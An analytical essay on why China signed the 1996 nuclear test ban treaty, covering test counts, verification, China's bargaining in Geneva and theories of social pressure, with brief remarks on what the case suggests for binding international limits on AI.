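# Why China signed the nuclear test ban in 1996, and what it suggests about binding limits on AI

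## Nuclear testing, the test ban treaty and where China stood in 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere. Diplomats negotiated it in Geneva between January 1994 and August 1996. China signed on 24 September 1996, the day the treaty opened for signature and eight weeks after its last declared nuclear test. China had tested about 45 times since 1964, compared with more than 1,000 American tests, and its weapons scientists had complained that a ban would make the gap permanent. The treaty has never entered into force and China has not ratified it, but China has announced no test since signing.

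### What a test tells a weapons designer

In a nuclear test, designers predict what a device will do, set it off, measure the result and correct their calculations. A state can build a crude bomb without testing. The National Academy of Sciences report *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) points out that the Hiroshima bomb had never been tested in an explosion. That bomb also weighed about 8,000 pounds. Designers use tests to develop weapons that are light and powerful and need little nuclear material. A warhead's weight helps determine which missiles can carry it. Making warheads small and light enough for mobile missiles, or for missiles that carry several warheads each, is usually called miniaturisation.

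Ten years later another American panel concluded, in the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), that under a ban a state that has already tested weapons can deploy with confidence only designs within the range of those it tested. It can still build more warheads, and new missiles to carry them.

A ban therefore requires some states to give up much more than others. Kulacki (2025), in *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests*, describes a law of diminishing returns, in which the more tests a state has done, the less it learns from each new one. American designers would probably have learned little from a 1,031st test, while Chinese designers might have learned a good deal from a 46th. The expert in Scientific American's *Resuming U.S. Nuclear Tests Is Reckless and Dangerous, One Expert Says* similarly thinks that only Russia and, much more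 so, China would really learn from a return to testing.

Chinese weapons scientists understood this before the talks began. In June 1993 a group of them told an American delegation in Beijing that a ban would freeze an enormous disparity and that the United States and Russia should stop testing first, without conditions. This account comes from the visitors' notes, the Natural Resources Defense Council's *The Comprehensive Test Ban*, which at first went only to officials and specialists. Kulacki heard a sharper version of the argument in Beijing in 2002, when a scientist who had played a key role in the testing programme told colleagues that the two nuclear superpowers had wanted the treaty to lock in their advantage over China.

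The argument has limits, because a low test count partly reflects modest aims. When one of the American visitors suggested in 1993 that China had tested so little because it had so few types of warhead, a senior Chinese scientist agreed. The National Academy of Sciences panel judged that China could expand its arsenal considerably, and put several warheads on one missile, using types it had already tested. So by accepting a ban, China mostly gave up the chance to develop better warheads later. How much that mattered in 1996 depends on how advanced its designs already were.

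### The numbers

The figures below cover the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states. The test totals come from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The American warhead figure is an official one from the U.S. government's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2014), and the other warhead figures are estimates for 1995 from Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*.

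| State | Nuclear tests | Last test | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 | 11,011 (1996) |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | 715 | October 1990 | about 18,200 |
| France | 210 | January 1996 | about 500 |
| Britain | 45 | November 1991 | about 230 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 | about 230 |

The United States had tested about 23 times as often as China and had about 47 times as many warheads. In 1962 alone it carried out 96 tests, more than twice China's total over 32 years. The Chinese warhead figure is the least certain in the table because China does not publish one. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) lists China among the countries that refuse to give even basic information about their arsenals.

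Test counts vary a little with the counting rules, but not enough to change the picture much. In *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, Zhang goes through China's programme test by test and arrives at 46, a figure that Zhao (2026) repeats in *The Bomb is Back*, a review of the book. Some American lists give 1,054 for the United States because they add 24 joint tests with Britain. The 715 Soviet tests involved 969 explosions, since the usual definition treats near-simultaneous explosions at one place as a single test. The American and Soviet totals also include "peaceful nuclear explosions", which were for civilian purposes such as excavation. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear dangers, lists 27 American and 116 Soviet explosions of this kind.

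Britain had conducted as many nuclear tests as China, but China had only its own results to draw on. Britain had carried out 24 of its tests jointly with the United States, and its weapons establishment works closely with the American laboratories.

### What the treaty bans and how anyone would know

Each party to the treaty promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", or help anyone else do so. The words "any other" cover peaceful nuclear explosions, which China at first wanted the treaty to allow. A conference every ten years may reconsider the ban on peaceful explosions if a party asks. The treaty has no end date, but a party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Signature on Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* sets out these provisions.

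The treaty does not give a technical definition of a nuclear explosion. According to the US State Department, all parties understood by the end of the talks that the limit was "zero yield", so even a tiny nuclear explosion would break it. The treaty still allows computer modelling and subcritical experiments, in which scientists shock nuclear material with ordinary explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Although the limit is clear in physics, outsiders have trouble telling whether an experiment crosses it. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis notes that experiments on either side of the limit use similar, perhaps identical, equipment.

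For anything larger, the treaty provides a worldwide network of sensors, the International Monitoring System. Horschig (2025), in *Fragile Consensus?*, lists its four technologies:

- seismic stations, which pick up shaking in the ground
- hydroacoustic stations, which listen for sound in the oceans
- infrasound stations, which listen for very low sound in the air
- radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive traces

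States also watch each other with their own satellites and seismic stations, known as national technical means. If a party still suspects a test, it can ask for clarification and then for an on-site inspection by international inspectors.

The network can detect explosions far smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, which had the force of about 13,000 tons of TNT. The National Research Council calculated that in 2007 the network's main seismic stations alone had a 90 percent chance of detecting an ordinary underground explosion of about 90 tons in favourable rock in Asia, Europe or North Africa. Remote sensors will almost certainly miss explosions below about a ton, but the council's panel could not identify any significant advantage a state would gain from tests that small.

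The treaty's legal weakness is that any one of the 44 states listed in its Annex 2 can block it indefinitely, because it enters into force 180 days after all of them have ratified it. In October 2025 the Arms Control Association counted nine that had not, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Until they ratify, the sensors can operate, but no one can demand an inspection. This was foreseeable in 1996. Arnett observed in the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, that only India had declared unconditionally that it would not sign, and that its refusal could keep the treaty from full legal force.

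### Moratorium, signature and ratification

People often say that China "accepted the test ban", which runs together commitments of quite different strength.

A moratorium is a halt to testing that a state declares for itself. The state can start it immediately and end it without breaking a treaty. Signing a treaty declares an intention to join. A signature has some legal weight even before the treaty is in force, because a signatory must not act to defeat the treaty's central purpose. *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing?*, a commentary from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, concludes that the United States could not legally test unless it first formally withdrew. The same reasoning would apply to China. Ratification is the later domestic act that fully binds a state once the treaty is in force.

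In 1996 China declared a moratorium and signed. It has not ratified, which leaves it in the same legal position as the United States.

### How China got there

- **5 October 1993.** China pledged to work for a treaty "no later than 1996". It had just set off a device at Lop Nur, its test site in the north-western region of Xinjiang, although more than 20 countries had urged it not to, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on Nuclear Testing by China* (1993). Six more Chinese tests followed.
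- **January 1994.** Negotiations opened at the Conference on Disarmament, a body in Geneva that works by consensus.
- **August 1995.** In a statement that the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, circulated to its members, China said it would stop testing once the treaty entered into force.
- **8 June 1996.** China tested again. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996), issued the same day, it announced one more test before September and a moratorium after that. A week earlier, The Independent reported, it had given up its demand for an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions.
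- **29 July 1996.** China carried out its last declared test and announced a moratorium from the following day.
- **10 September 1996.** The UN General Assembly approved the treaty text by 158 votes to 3, with India among the three.
- **24 September 1996.** China signed, second only to the United States.

China changed its position between August 1995 and June 1996. Under the earlier position, it would have no promise in effect today, because the treaty is still not in force. The moratorium took effect at once and did not depend on what India or any other country did.

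### The puzzle

China agreed to stop testing when it had far less test data than the United States or Russia, and more to gain from further tests. Arnett called its acceptance of the treaty a watershed in its arms control policy. The decision is less puzzling given that India had voted against the text two weeks before China signed, so China knew that the treaty might not bind anyone for years. China also kept a right to withdraw. But it had no need to stop testing in July if it wanted only to sign a treaty that committed it to little.

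Official Chinese explanations give several reasons, so they do not settle why China signed. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1996) presents the testing moratorium it announced as a response to the appeal of the many states without nuclear weapons. The next paragraph adds that China has already built a "capable and effective" nuclear force. CISAC's *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford study of the talks, also mentions the effective force, along with a wish to keep up with the trend of the modern world and the priority of economic development, for which China needed peaceful surroundings.

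Those reasons roughly match the explanations scholars have debated since. One is that China signed to protect its standing, because holding out would have left it isolated and looking irresponsible. Another is that China's weapons designers had already finished the tests they needed, so it gave up little by stopping. The third is that China expected to gain overall, through calmer relations with its trading partners and limits on its neighbours' nuclear programmes. These explanations may all be partly true, and it is hard to tell which of the reasons China would not have signed without.

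China's reasons for signing matter for binding limits on AI, meaning international obligations that restrict how states and companies build or use AI systems, with some means of checking compliance. In 1996 China accepted a rule that might hold it behind a rival, on weapons it described as necessary for its survival. This counts against the common objection that it would never accept such a rule on AI. If China signed mainly for its international standing, pressure from third countries could matter a lot in AI diplomacy. If it stopped testing because its weapon designers had finished their work, an AI limit might have to wait until China had the systems it wanted, which could be too late. If it signed for the gains, someone would have to work out what to offer it. In any of these cases, checking compliance would be a separate problem, because computation in a data centre does not produce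 tremors that other countries can detect, as a nuclear explosion does.

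## What China demanded and gave up in the treaty talks

China's bargaining in Geneva is a better guide to its priorities than its official explanations, because a delegation has to decide which demands to drop and which to fight for. China gave up its demand for a pledge against using nuclear weapons first and nearly all of its claim to peaceful nuclear explosions. It fought over the inspection rules until August 1996, when it told the United States that it could not sign unless they were changed. It got more or less what it had asked for on the rule for entry into force.

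The Conference on Disarmament works by consensus, so any member could hold up the text. By September 1994 the negotiators had a draft of 95 pages, with more than a thousand pairs of brackets around disputed words. That count comes from ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a report that a group of British non-governmental organisations published during the talks. The five nuclear-weapon states also met separately, and by 1996 they were meeting every week. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks in their final year, issued an outline on 28 March 1996, a clean draft on 28 May, a version on 28 June that was meant to be final, and the final version on 14 August.

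Much of what outsiders know about the closed meetings comes from one observer, Johnson, whose *Unfinished Business* (2009) draws on notes from Geneva and later interviews with the negotiators, including China's ambassador, Sha Zukang. Johnson had earlier coordinated Greenpeace's campaign for a test ban, so she was not neutral about demands that would have weakened the treaty. The best source for China's own account is a long speech Sha gave on 28 March, in the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Third Plenary Meeting* (1996).

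### The scope of the ban

In 1994 China proposed a ban on any nuclear-weapon test explosion "which releases nuclear energy". This would have banned even tiny weapon-test explosions but left civilian nuclear explosions legal.

China was stricter on tiny explosions than the other four nuclear-weapon states, which all wanted to allow some. According to ACRONYM, the United States wanted to allow explosions equal to about 1.8 kilograms of TNT, and Britain would accept 40 to 50 kilograms. Russia wanted up to 10 tons, and France reportedly favoured 100 to 300 tons. The smallest of these explosions are called hydronuclear experiments, and weapons scientists need sophisticated technology to learn much from them. ACRONYM attributes China's position to a fear that it lacked this technology, in which case an exemption would have helped only its rivals. The same fear would explain reports that China preferred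 a threshold in the hundreds of tons if there had to be one. Sha gave a more technical reason, that the phrase distinguished the new treaty from older ones that had banned tests only in certain places or above a certain size.

France and the United States accepted a ban with no threshold in August 1995, Britain followed in September, and Russia did so formally in May 1996. China withdrew its phrase on 28 March 1996, and Sha explained that most countries now agreed on having no threshold. China gave up little by withdrawing it, since the others now shared its position. The final text uses wording that Australia had proposed in March 1995. China still objected to the part that banned "any other nuclear explosion".

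### Peaceful nuclear explosions

China wanted the treaty to let the five nuclear-weapon states carry out nuclear explosions for civilian purposes. Sha argued that a disarmament treaty should not hinder peaceful science. He said that China, a populous developing country short of energy and minerals, "cannot abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology". He noted that the NPT also provided for such explosions, and thought that a strict approval procedure and on-site international monitors could prevent misuse.

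Almost every other delegation opposed an exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions. A nuclear device for moving earth is essentially the same as a bomb, so nobody could rule out that its designers had learned something of military use. An exemption would also have given weapons laboratories a permanent reason to keep their design teams. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tried peaceful explosions and given them up. India proposed extending the right to any party that had already carried out a peaceful nuclear explosion, which is what India called its 1974 test. Johnson reads this as an attempt to cause trouble for China, since India can hardly have expected the proposal to succeed.

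In February 1996 Iran proposed a compromise in a draft treaty that would have allowed a peaceful nuclear explosion if four-fifths of the parties agreed. Several delegations liked the idea because they thought no request would ever get that many votes. They lost interest when campaigners pointed out that a state could do weapons research under cover of preparing a request. China then sought a separate article on peaceful explosions in the private meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states, but Ramaker's draft of 28 May had no exemption for them.

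On 6 June Sha told the Conference that China was "ready to go along with a temporary ban on PNEs" (peaceful nuclear explosions). A week later Canada replied that the concept had no support, and suggested that China put its view in a formal statement rather than in the treaty. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1996) contains this exchange. On 18 June China proposed that the treaty's review conferences routinely consider the question of peaceful explosions. Canada had declared itself "allergic" to such explosions, but it then worked with China on a weaker version of the proposal, which Ramaker included in his text of 28 June.

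Under that compromise, a party can ask one of the ten-yearly review conferences to reconsider the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions. If the conference agrees by consensus, it recommends an amendment that rules out any military benefit from them. A special amendment conference must then agree by consensus. One state can therefore block the request at either stage, whereas blocking it under Iran's draft would have taken more than a fifth of the parties. China had secured little more than a mention of such explosions in the treaty.

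It is hard to say how much China really wanted the treaty to allow peaceful nuclear explosions. For the first two years, most delegates assumed the demand was a bargaining chip. Johnson reports that they began to doubt this as China kept putting effort and prestige into a demand that no other country supported. By June 1996 they worried that China had committed itself so strongly that it could not sign without some face-saving formula.

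### No first use

In 1964, China unilaterally pledged never to be the first to use nuclear weapons in a conflict. It wanted the treaty's preamble to mention this policy, known as no first use. It also wanted an article on security assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. These clauses would have pressed the other four nuclear-weapon states to match a policy China already had.

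The other four objected. Many states without nuclear weapons liked security assurances in principle but thought they belonged in another treaty. In his March outline, Ramaker put the article in brackets at the end, next to three other Chinese proposals on peaceful explosions, the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and the treaty's relation to other agreements. ACRONYM took this as a strong hint to China to move on.

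China seems to have dropped its demand for no first use without pressing it hard. Sha did not include it among the six major issues he went through on 28 March. The final preamble, which Ramaker did not change after 28 June, does not mention no first use or security assurances. China was still willing to reopen the text in August, but it did so over inspections.

### Whose evidence counts

The dispute over national technical means was about what evidence a state could use when it asked for an on-site inspection. China wanted to allow only data from the treaty's own monitoring network, which would serve all parties. Sha said that a few states controlled the best satellites and sensors, and that they could choose what to show and use "dubious information" to harass developing countries. He added that intelligence described as reliable had often turned out to be most unreliable. China had just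 been accused, on the basis of American intelligence, of selling uranium enrichment parts to Pakistan, which it denied.

Pakistan, India and several other non-aligned states sided with China. The United States, Russia and most of Europe opposed them, arguing that a cheat could work out what a known network would miss and plan a test accordingly, but could not do this with other countries' secret sensors. The Clinton administration also had the Senate in mind. According to ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), the administration had heard that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would refuse to certify the treaty as verifiable unless they could use their own information. American diplomats called the issue a "treaty breaker". They rejected a French proposal to give national data less weight than international data, and a South African proposal to have the treaty organisation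 evaluate national data.

China also tried to make monitoring more equal by adding satellites and detectors of electromagnetic pulses (bursts of radio energy from nuclear explosions) to the international network, so that every party would see the results. Most states did not want to pay for this. The agreed network has 321 stations on the ground and at sea and no satellites, though the parties may add satellites later. China also failed to keep out detectors for the radioactive gases that can leak from an underground test. Sha had called these detectors poor value, but 40 stations are to have them.

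The final text allows a request for an inspection to rest on data from the monitoring network, national technical means or both. It requires states to gather their information in line with international law and with respect for sovereignty, which Russia understood to exclude espionage. A state that makes a frivolous or abusive request may have to pay the costs. China gave way on national technical means sometime in the summer of 1996 and had accepted Ramaker's wording by 14 August. It then focused on the vote needed to approve an inspection, which would limit what anyone could do with the evidence.

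### How many votes launch an inspection

The Executive Council, a body of 51 member states, decides whether to send inspectors. The United States at first wanted inspections to go ahead automatically unless a majority of the Council voted to stop them, which diplomats called a "red light" procedure. China wanted a "green light" procedure, in which two-thirds of the members had to vote for an inspection before it could happen. India, Pakistan, Israel and Russia also wanted the Council to approve each inspection, because they too worried about harassment or spying.

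Western countries argued that inspections had to happen quickly. Xenon-133, one of the radioactive gases that can reveal a test, loses half its strength every five days. China had proposed a compulsory consultation period that could have delayed an inspection by three weeks, by which time only about 5 percent of the gas would remain. The final rules require inspectors to arrive within a week of the request, when nearly 40 percent would be left.

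In his May draft, Ramaker proposed that a simple majority could approve an inspection. The United States did not want inspections to require a vote but said it could accept this. Sha replied in June that the treaty already required a two-thirds majority for matters of substance, and that sending inspectors into a country was clearly one.

The table shows what each rule would mean in practice. The last column gives the number of votes needed from the other 34 members if all 17 from North America, Western Europe and Eastern Europe vote in favour. Those 17 are only a rough guide to the American camp, since Russia is in the Eastern European group and Japan and Australia are in none of these groups.

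| Rule | Votes needed to launch | Members who can stop it | Votes needed from other regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic unless a majority objects (first American preference) | none | 26, by voting against | none |
| Simple majority (drafts of 28 May and 28 June) | 26 | 26, by not voting in favour | 9 |
| At least 30 votes (final text) | 30 | 22, by not voting in favour | 13 |
| Two-thirds (China's preference) | 34 | 18, by not voting in favour | 17 |

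The rule counts votes in favour out of the whole Council, so a member that abstains or stays away helps the state under suspicion. ACRONYM reports that China considered 30 votes the lowest threshold that would keep the United States and its allies from being sure of winning regardless of the evidence.

In June 1996 China lowered the majority it wanted for approving an on-site inspection from two-thirds of the Executive Council to three-fifths. Britain, France and Russia were willing to accept this if China accepted national technical means. The United States refused to go above a simple majority, so Jaap Ramaker, who chaired the negotiations, kept that rule in his text of 28 June. On 1 August an American speaker told the Conference on Disarmament that President Clinton would support this text "without change". Within two weeks the United States agreed to change it, after China's ambassador,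 Sha Zukang, had made clear in private talks that China could not sign otherwise and the other nuclear-weapon states had pressed the Americans to settle. The new rule required "at least 30 affirmative votes", just under three-fifths of the council's 51 members.

Ramaker presented this as one of several procedural adjustments, although it was the only substantive change after 28 June. India, which had been told the text was closed, was furious.

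China initially wanted 34 Council votes to be required for an inspection, while the United States backed the draft's 26. Each moved by four, and they settled on 30. China accepted foreign intelligence as evidence, and in return the higher threshold gave it a better chance of persuading enough states to disregard that evidence. Once inspectors are in the country, though, the inspection continues unless a majority of the Council votes to end it early. Inspectors need a further vote to drill, and the inspected state may shield sensitive sites that have nothing to do with testing.

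### Which states must ratify

Most treaties of this kind take effect once a certain number of states have ratified. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 needed any 65 states. China wanted the test ban to require ratification by a named list of states, covering every state that the IAEA knew to have nuclear reactors or research programmes. Sha argued that the treaty had two purposes, disarmament and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and that it could achieve neither if a state capable of building a bomb stayed out. Sha also rejected a rule that named only the five nuclear-weapon states, calling it a kind of political discrimination.

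The long list was meant to cover India, Israel and Pakistan without singling them out. All three had nuclear programmes and had not joined the NPT. Sha later confirmed to Johnson that binding them was a very important aim for China. India mattered most because it was a neighbour and rival that had carried out one nuclear explosion and was keeping open the option of more.

If the test ban had used the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for entry into force, it would probably have taken effect within a few years without India. China would then have had to either ratify and be bound while India remained free to test, or stay out of a working treaty and become the obvious obstacle. Under the actual rule, the treaty takes effect only after all 44 Annex 2 states ratify, so even if China ratifies, it will not be bound by the full obligations until India ratifies too. If India never does, China has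 only the weaker duties of a signatory, and most of the blame for the delay falls on others.

The rule protected China only from a one-sided legal commitment. It could not stop India from testing, and it left China without the right to demand an inspection there.

Australia, Japan and others wanted the treaty to enter into force once a set number of states had ratified it. The United States wanted to require ratification by the five nuclear-weapon states, and suggested a conference that could waive the remaining conditions after two years. On 20 June India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, announced that India would not sign the treaty as it stood and would not accept a text that made entry into force depend on India's ratification. Ramaker proposed a more flexible, four-stage rule the same day, but Britain and Russia rejected it at once. The text of 28 June included the list of 44 states whose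 ratification was required, including India. Ghose said in July that countries insisting on India's inclusion "did not want the Treaty to enter into force".

China had to concede little on the rule for the treaty's entry into force, but it was not alone in wanting a strict one. Britain and Russia pushed at least as hard, and Pakistan and Egypt wanted a strict rule to bind India and Israel. One senior European diplomat called the entry-into-force article "Britain's Revenge", and some observers suspected that Britain was retaliating against the United States for sidelining it over the ban on tiny explosions. Ramaker feared that China and Russia would reject any draft with a looser rule, but Johnson doubts that they would have. Sha described inspections and peaceful explosions as make-or-break issues, but never described entry into force that way.

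### Was China playing for time?

The scholars Bates Gill and Evan Medeiros have suggested that some of China's demands were meant to give it more time to test. By February 1996 China was the only nuclear-weapon state still testing, and a treaty ready for signature in 1995 would have made its remaining tests much harder to defend. If the demands were meant to cause delay, one would expect China to hold on to some that nobody else supported and to drop them as its test programme ended.

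| Demand | Who else wanted it | When China moved |
|---|---|---|
| "Releases nuclear energy" in the scope | Nobody, but others came to accept a ban with no threshold | 28 March 1996 |
| Peaceful nuclear explosions | Almost nobody | 6 June 1996 |
| No first use and security assurances | Some non-aligned states, in principle | By 28 June 1996 |
| No national technical means | Pakistan, India, several non-aligned states | By 14 August 1996 |
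| Two-thirds vote for inspections | India, Pakistan and others wanted a strict vote | June 1996, settled in August |
| Ratification by India, Israel and Pakistan | Britain, Russia, Pakistan, Egypt | Did not need to |

China's demand to allow peaceful nuclear explosions fits the pattern well. China maintained it for more than two years and backed down on 6 June 1996, two days before its second-to-last test. It may have backed down because it no longer needed the delay, or because it wanted to soften the reaction to the test. Germany's foreign minister connected the two events, saying that the test devalued China's new flexibility. The demand for no first use also fits, although China could easily have made it out of habit.

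The first chairman of the talks, Miguel Marín Bosch of Mexico, tried to finish before the NPT conference of April 1995. ACRONYM says that the nuclear-weapon states thwarted him, especially China, which wanted to go on testing, and France, which wanted to keep the option open until after its presidential election. In early 1996 China was still warning against artificial urgency, and it made nearly all of its important concessions in the last five months of the talks.

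But late concessions are normal in negotiations, and China was not the only state to make them. The other nuclear-weapon states spent most of the first twenty months of the talks arguing over how large an explosion the treaty should still allow them, and Russia did not formally accept a ban on explosions of any size until May 1996. China also had no legal need to delay the treaty, since the talks did not bar it from testing while they went on.

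The inspection dispute is the best evidence that not all of China's demands were stalling. The talks resumed on the day of China's last test, and Sha (1996) sent the Conference his government's statement on testing that same day in *Letter dated 29 July 1996 from the Head of the Delegation*. After that, China had no more tests to protect, yet it spent the next two weeks risking the treaty over how many votes should be needed to send inspectors. Its position on entry into force also makes little sense as a delaying tactic, because China accepted the list of 44 states as soon as Ramaker offered it.

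China says it negotiated in good faith throughout. On 28 March, Sha twice described its conduct as "positive, serious and responsible" and said that anyone who called it negative was either ignorant or politically motivated. China did keep to the 1996 deadline in its October 1993 pledge, which supports this account, but the pledge also left it three years in which to test. Johnson says China entered the talks in 1994 without having firmly decided to join the treaty at all. The most likely explanation is that China did not want to finish early, used its less popular demands partly to delay the talks, and bargained seriously in 1996 over the terms it expected to be bound by.

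## The case that China signed for its standing and under social pressure

Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, has made the fullest case that China signed the test ban because it cared what other countries thought of it. In *Social States*, Johnston (2007) argues that China joined a series of arms control bodies between 1980 and 2000 even though it could not expect to become more powerful by doing so. He argues that Chinese diplomats' years of working alongside other countries' diplomats made China more willing to accept limits.

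The test ban is a hard case for the theory. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros 2000) describes it as the first time China agreed with other countries to cap its own weapons capabilities and let them verify its compliance. China's earlier treaties, on Antarctica, outer space and the seabed, did not really limit its arsenal.

### Mimicking, social influence and persuasion

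Johnston studies socialisation, the process by which a newcomer adopts a group's ways through contact with it. In *Socialization in International Institutions*, Johnston (2003) criticises scholars for tending to conflate persuading a government with shaming it. *Social States* distinguishes three processes of socialisation.

A newcomer mimics others because it does not yet know the rules and copying them seems safe. Johnston's example is China's entry into the Conference on Disarmament around 1980. According to Ambrosetti's (2010) review of *Social States*, the foreign ministry built up a group of arms control specialists who learned to write working papers like everyone else's and to argue on technical grounds instead of making speeches.

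A government that has been persuaded comes to believe that the new conduct is right or sensible, and would presumably keep to it with nobody watching. Johnston finds persuasion in China's dealings with the ASEAN Regional Forum, a body where Asian and Pacific states discuss security.

Johnston sees the test ban as a case of social influence, in which a government goes along with the group to win approval or avoid disapproval, without changing its beliefs or being paid to change. Foot's review of the book draws attention to the possibility that a state's conduct can move towards a group's norms while its beliefs stay the same.

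In January 1996, before China signed, Johnston published an article on whether China's arms control policy reflected learning (new beliefs about security) or adaptation (new tactics for old aims). He found mostly adaptation. The complaint Kulacki heard from a weapons scientist in Beijing in 2002 fits that finding.

### How disapproval becomes a cost

Social influence works only if a government wants to be a certain kind of state. In the early 1990s, China wanted to be both a champion of the developing world and a respectable great power. Gill and Medeiros connect the second ambition to its leaders' efforts to repair China's image abroad, which had been damaged by the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Goldstein (2003), in *An Emerging China's Emerging Grand Strategy*, adds that an influential part of the foreign policy elite had come to see participation in multilateral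 bodies as something true great powers do.

The government also has to care about the particular countries judging it. Johnston's 2003 chapter says that a state can gain or lose status only with an audience it identifies with at least a little. China could easily dismiss American complaints about its tests, since the United States had tested far more. Complaints from developing countries that had never built a bomb were harder to dismiss.

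The audience also has to be able to see what the government does. A nuclear test of any useful size shakes the ground enough to be detected, and votes and signatures are on the record. Where conduct is harder to see, a government's concern for its image may change very little. In August 1995 the ASEAN Regional Forum encouraged its members to publish statements of their defence policy, and three months later China issued a 34-page white paper on arms control. Gill and Medeiros found that most of its contents were already public. China had answered its critics while giving up almost nothing, and it could not have done the same by stopping only some of its nuclear tests.

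Finally, social pressure grows with the number of countries that disapprove. *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments* (Johnston 2001) uses this to question the common view that small groups cooperate best. Small groups have fewer members to monitor and reward, which is an advantage if cooperation depends on rewards and punishments. But a large group may do better if cooperation depends on praise and blame, because it contains more possible critics and a lone holdout is easier to notice. The test ban talks had a large audience, since more than 50 states that were not members of the Conference on Disarmament could take part in its work, and the treaty was going to the UN General Assembly afterwards.

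Approval, which Johnston calls "backpatting", works the same way. Goldstein gives an example from the Asian financial crisis of 1998. China's central bank governor promised to hold the currency's value as part of the country's "responsible attitude", and the visiting president of the European Commission called China the pillar of the region's stability.

### The pressure on China from 1994 to 1996

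When the talks opened in January 1994, China was the only one of the five nuclear-weapon states still testing. *Embedding the CTBT in norms law and practice* (Johnson, 2013) points out that China went on testing once or twice a year during the talks, then signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature.

China was the only country testing nuclear weapons until France resumed its tests in September 1995. The French tests caused anger in Asia and the Pacific, which was directed at both countries. In December the UN General Assembly passed a resolution urging an end to nuclear testing, and China voted against it. The vote was awkward for a government that had called for nuclear disarmament for decades. France carried out its last test in January 1996, which left China as the only country still testing.

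Other delegations also pressed China in person to stop testing. On 28 March 1996, at the Conference on Disarmament meeting where Sha Zukang gave his long defence of China's positions, Austria's ambassador spoke first. He appealed to China, as "the only country which still intends to proceed" with tests, to join the others' moratorium until the treaty took effect. Brazil's ambassador spoke next. He did not name China, but he called tests "disturbing remnants of a bygone era" and said the reaction to the latest ones had shown that the world no longer tolerated them. He then welcomed recent steps by the United States, Britain and France, but mentioned none by China.

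The Austrian ambassador also counted on social pressure to make the treaty work. Some delegations wanted the ban to cover every conceivable activity. He replied that this was unnecessary because public opinion and campaigning groups would react strongly to anything that went against the treaty's spirit, even if its text allowed it.

Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had a more direct grievance because they are close to the Lop Nor test site. All three formally protested about the environmental damage they feared, and demonstrators gathered at Chinese embassies in their capitals. China was actively seeking the good opinion of these countries. In April 1996 it signed a treaty on military confidence-building with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. According to Goldstein, China cited that treaty at every opportunity as proof that it was no threat to its neighbours.

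In early July China's president, Jiang Zemin, said that China "fully understands the concerns of Central Asian states" about the environment, but that there was no evidence of harm. Even acknowledging the complaint was a kind of concession, though China tested again about three weeks later.

None of these tests broke a treaty that China had joined. George Bunn, a former American arms control negotiator, later asked in *The Status of Norms Against Nuclear Testing* whether most of the world would condemn new tests as if a norm against them already existed, even before the ban was in force. China had faced something similar in 1996, when other governments criticised it for testing, though the United States and the Soviet Union had done so hundreds of times.

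As far as anyone can show, this pressure did not end the tests early. China carried out six during the talks, two of them after France had stopped. The pressure may have prevented one test. Gill and Medeiros report that some analysts thought China had cancelled a test planned for autumn 1995, partly to calm its neighbours and partly to avoid a further cut in Japanese aid. The evidence comes from press reports at the time, and China has never published a list of tests it decided against.

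### The statement of 29 July 1996

China announced a moratorium on the day of its last test, and the reason the government gave closely fits Johnston's theory. It called the decision "a response to the appeal of the vast number of non-nuclear-weapon states" and a step towards disarmament. It did not present the halt as a concession to the United States or as part of a bargain. Gill and Medeiros read the passage as recognising the pressure on China, especially from the developing world, and conclude that foreign opinion was an important influence on the decision.

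The statement is weaker evidence than it looks. A government that had stopped testing for another reason would still have wanted to present the halt as a response to the world's appeals, since that earns goodwill without further concessions. The appeals were also old by then, and China had tested in spite of them since 1993. China also cited its effective nuclear force in the statement, which might be another reason why July 1996 was a convenient time to heed them.

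Still, judging by the audience they chose, Chinese leaders thought the opinion of states without nuclear weapons was worth courting, and expected those states to see an immediate halt to testing as a response to them. If China had kept to its 1995 position, it would have gone to the signing ceremony as the only nuclear-weapon state without a moratorium.

### What the treaty cost China

Johnston's argument holds only if the treaty hurt China militarily, because he uses the desire for status to explain why China accepted that harm.

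According to Ambrosetti's summary, the treaty's burden fell on the Chinese military, which wanted to complete its nuclear programme. Gill and Medeiros also describe deep reservations among military scientists and say the treaty would constrain the modernisation of China's weapons. The other four nuclear-weapon states could partly replace testing with computer simulation, and there were no firm signs in 1996 that China could do the same. *Coercive Engagement*, a study that rejects Johnston's theory, agrees with him that the treaty put China's weapons programme at a material disadvantage.

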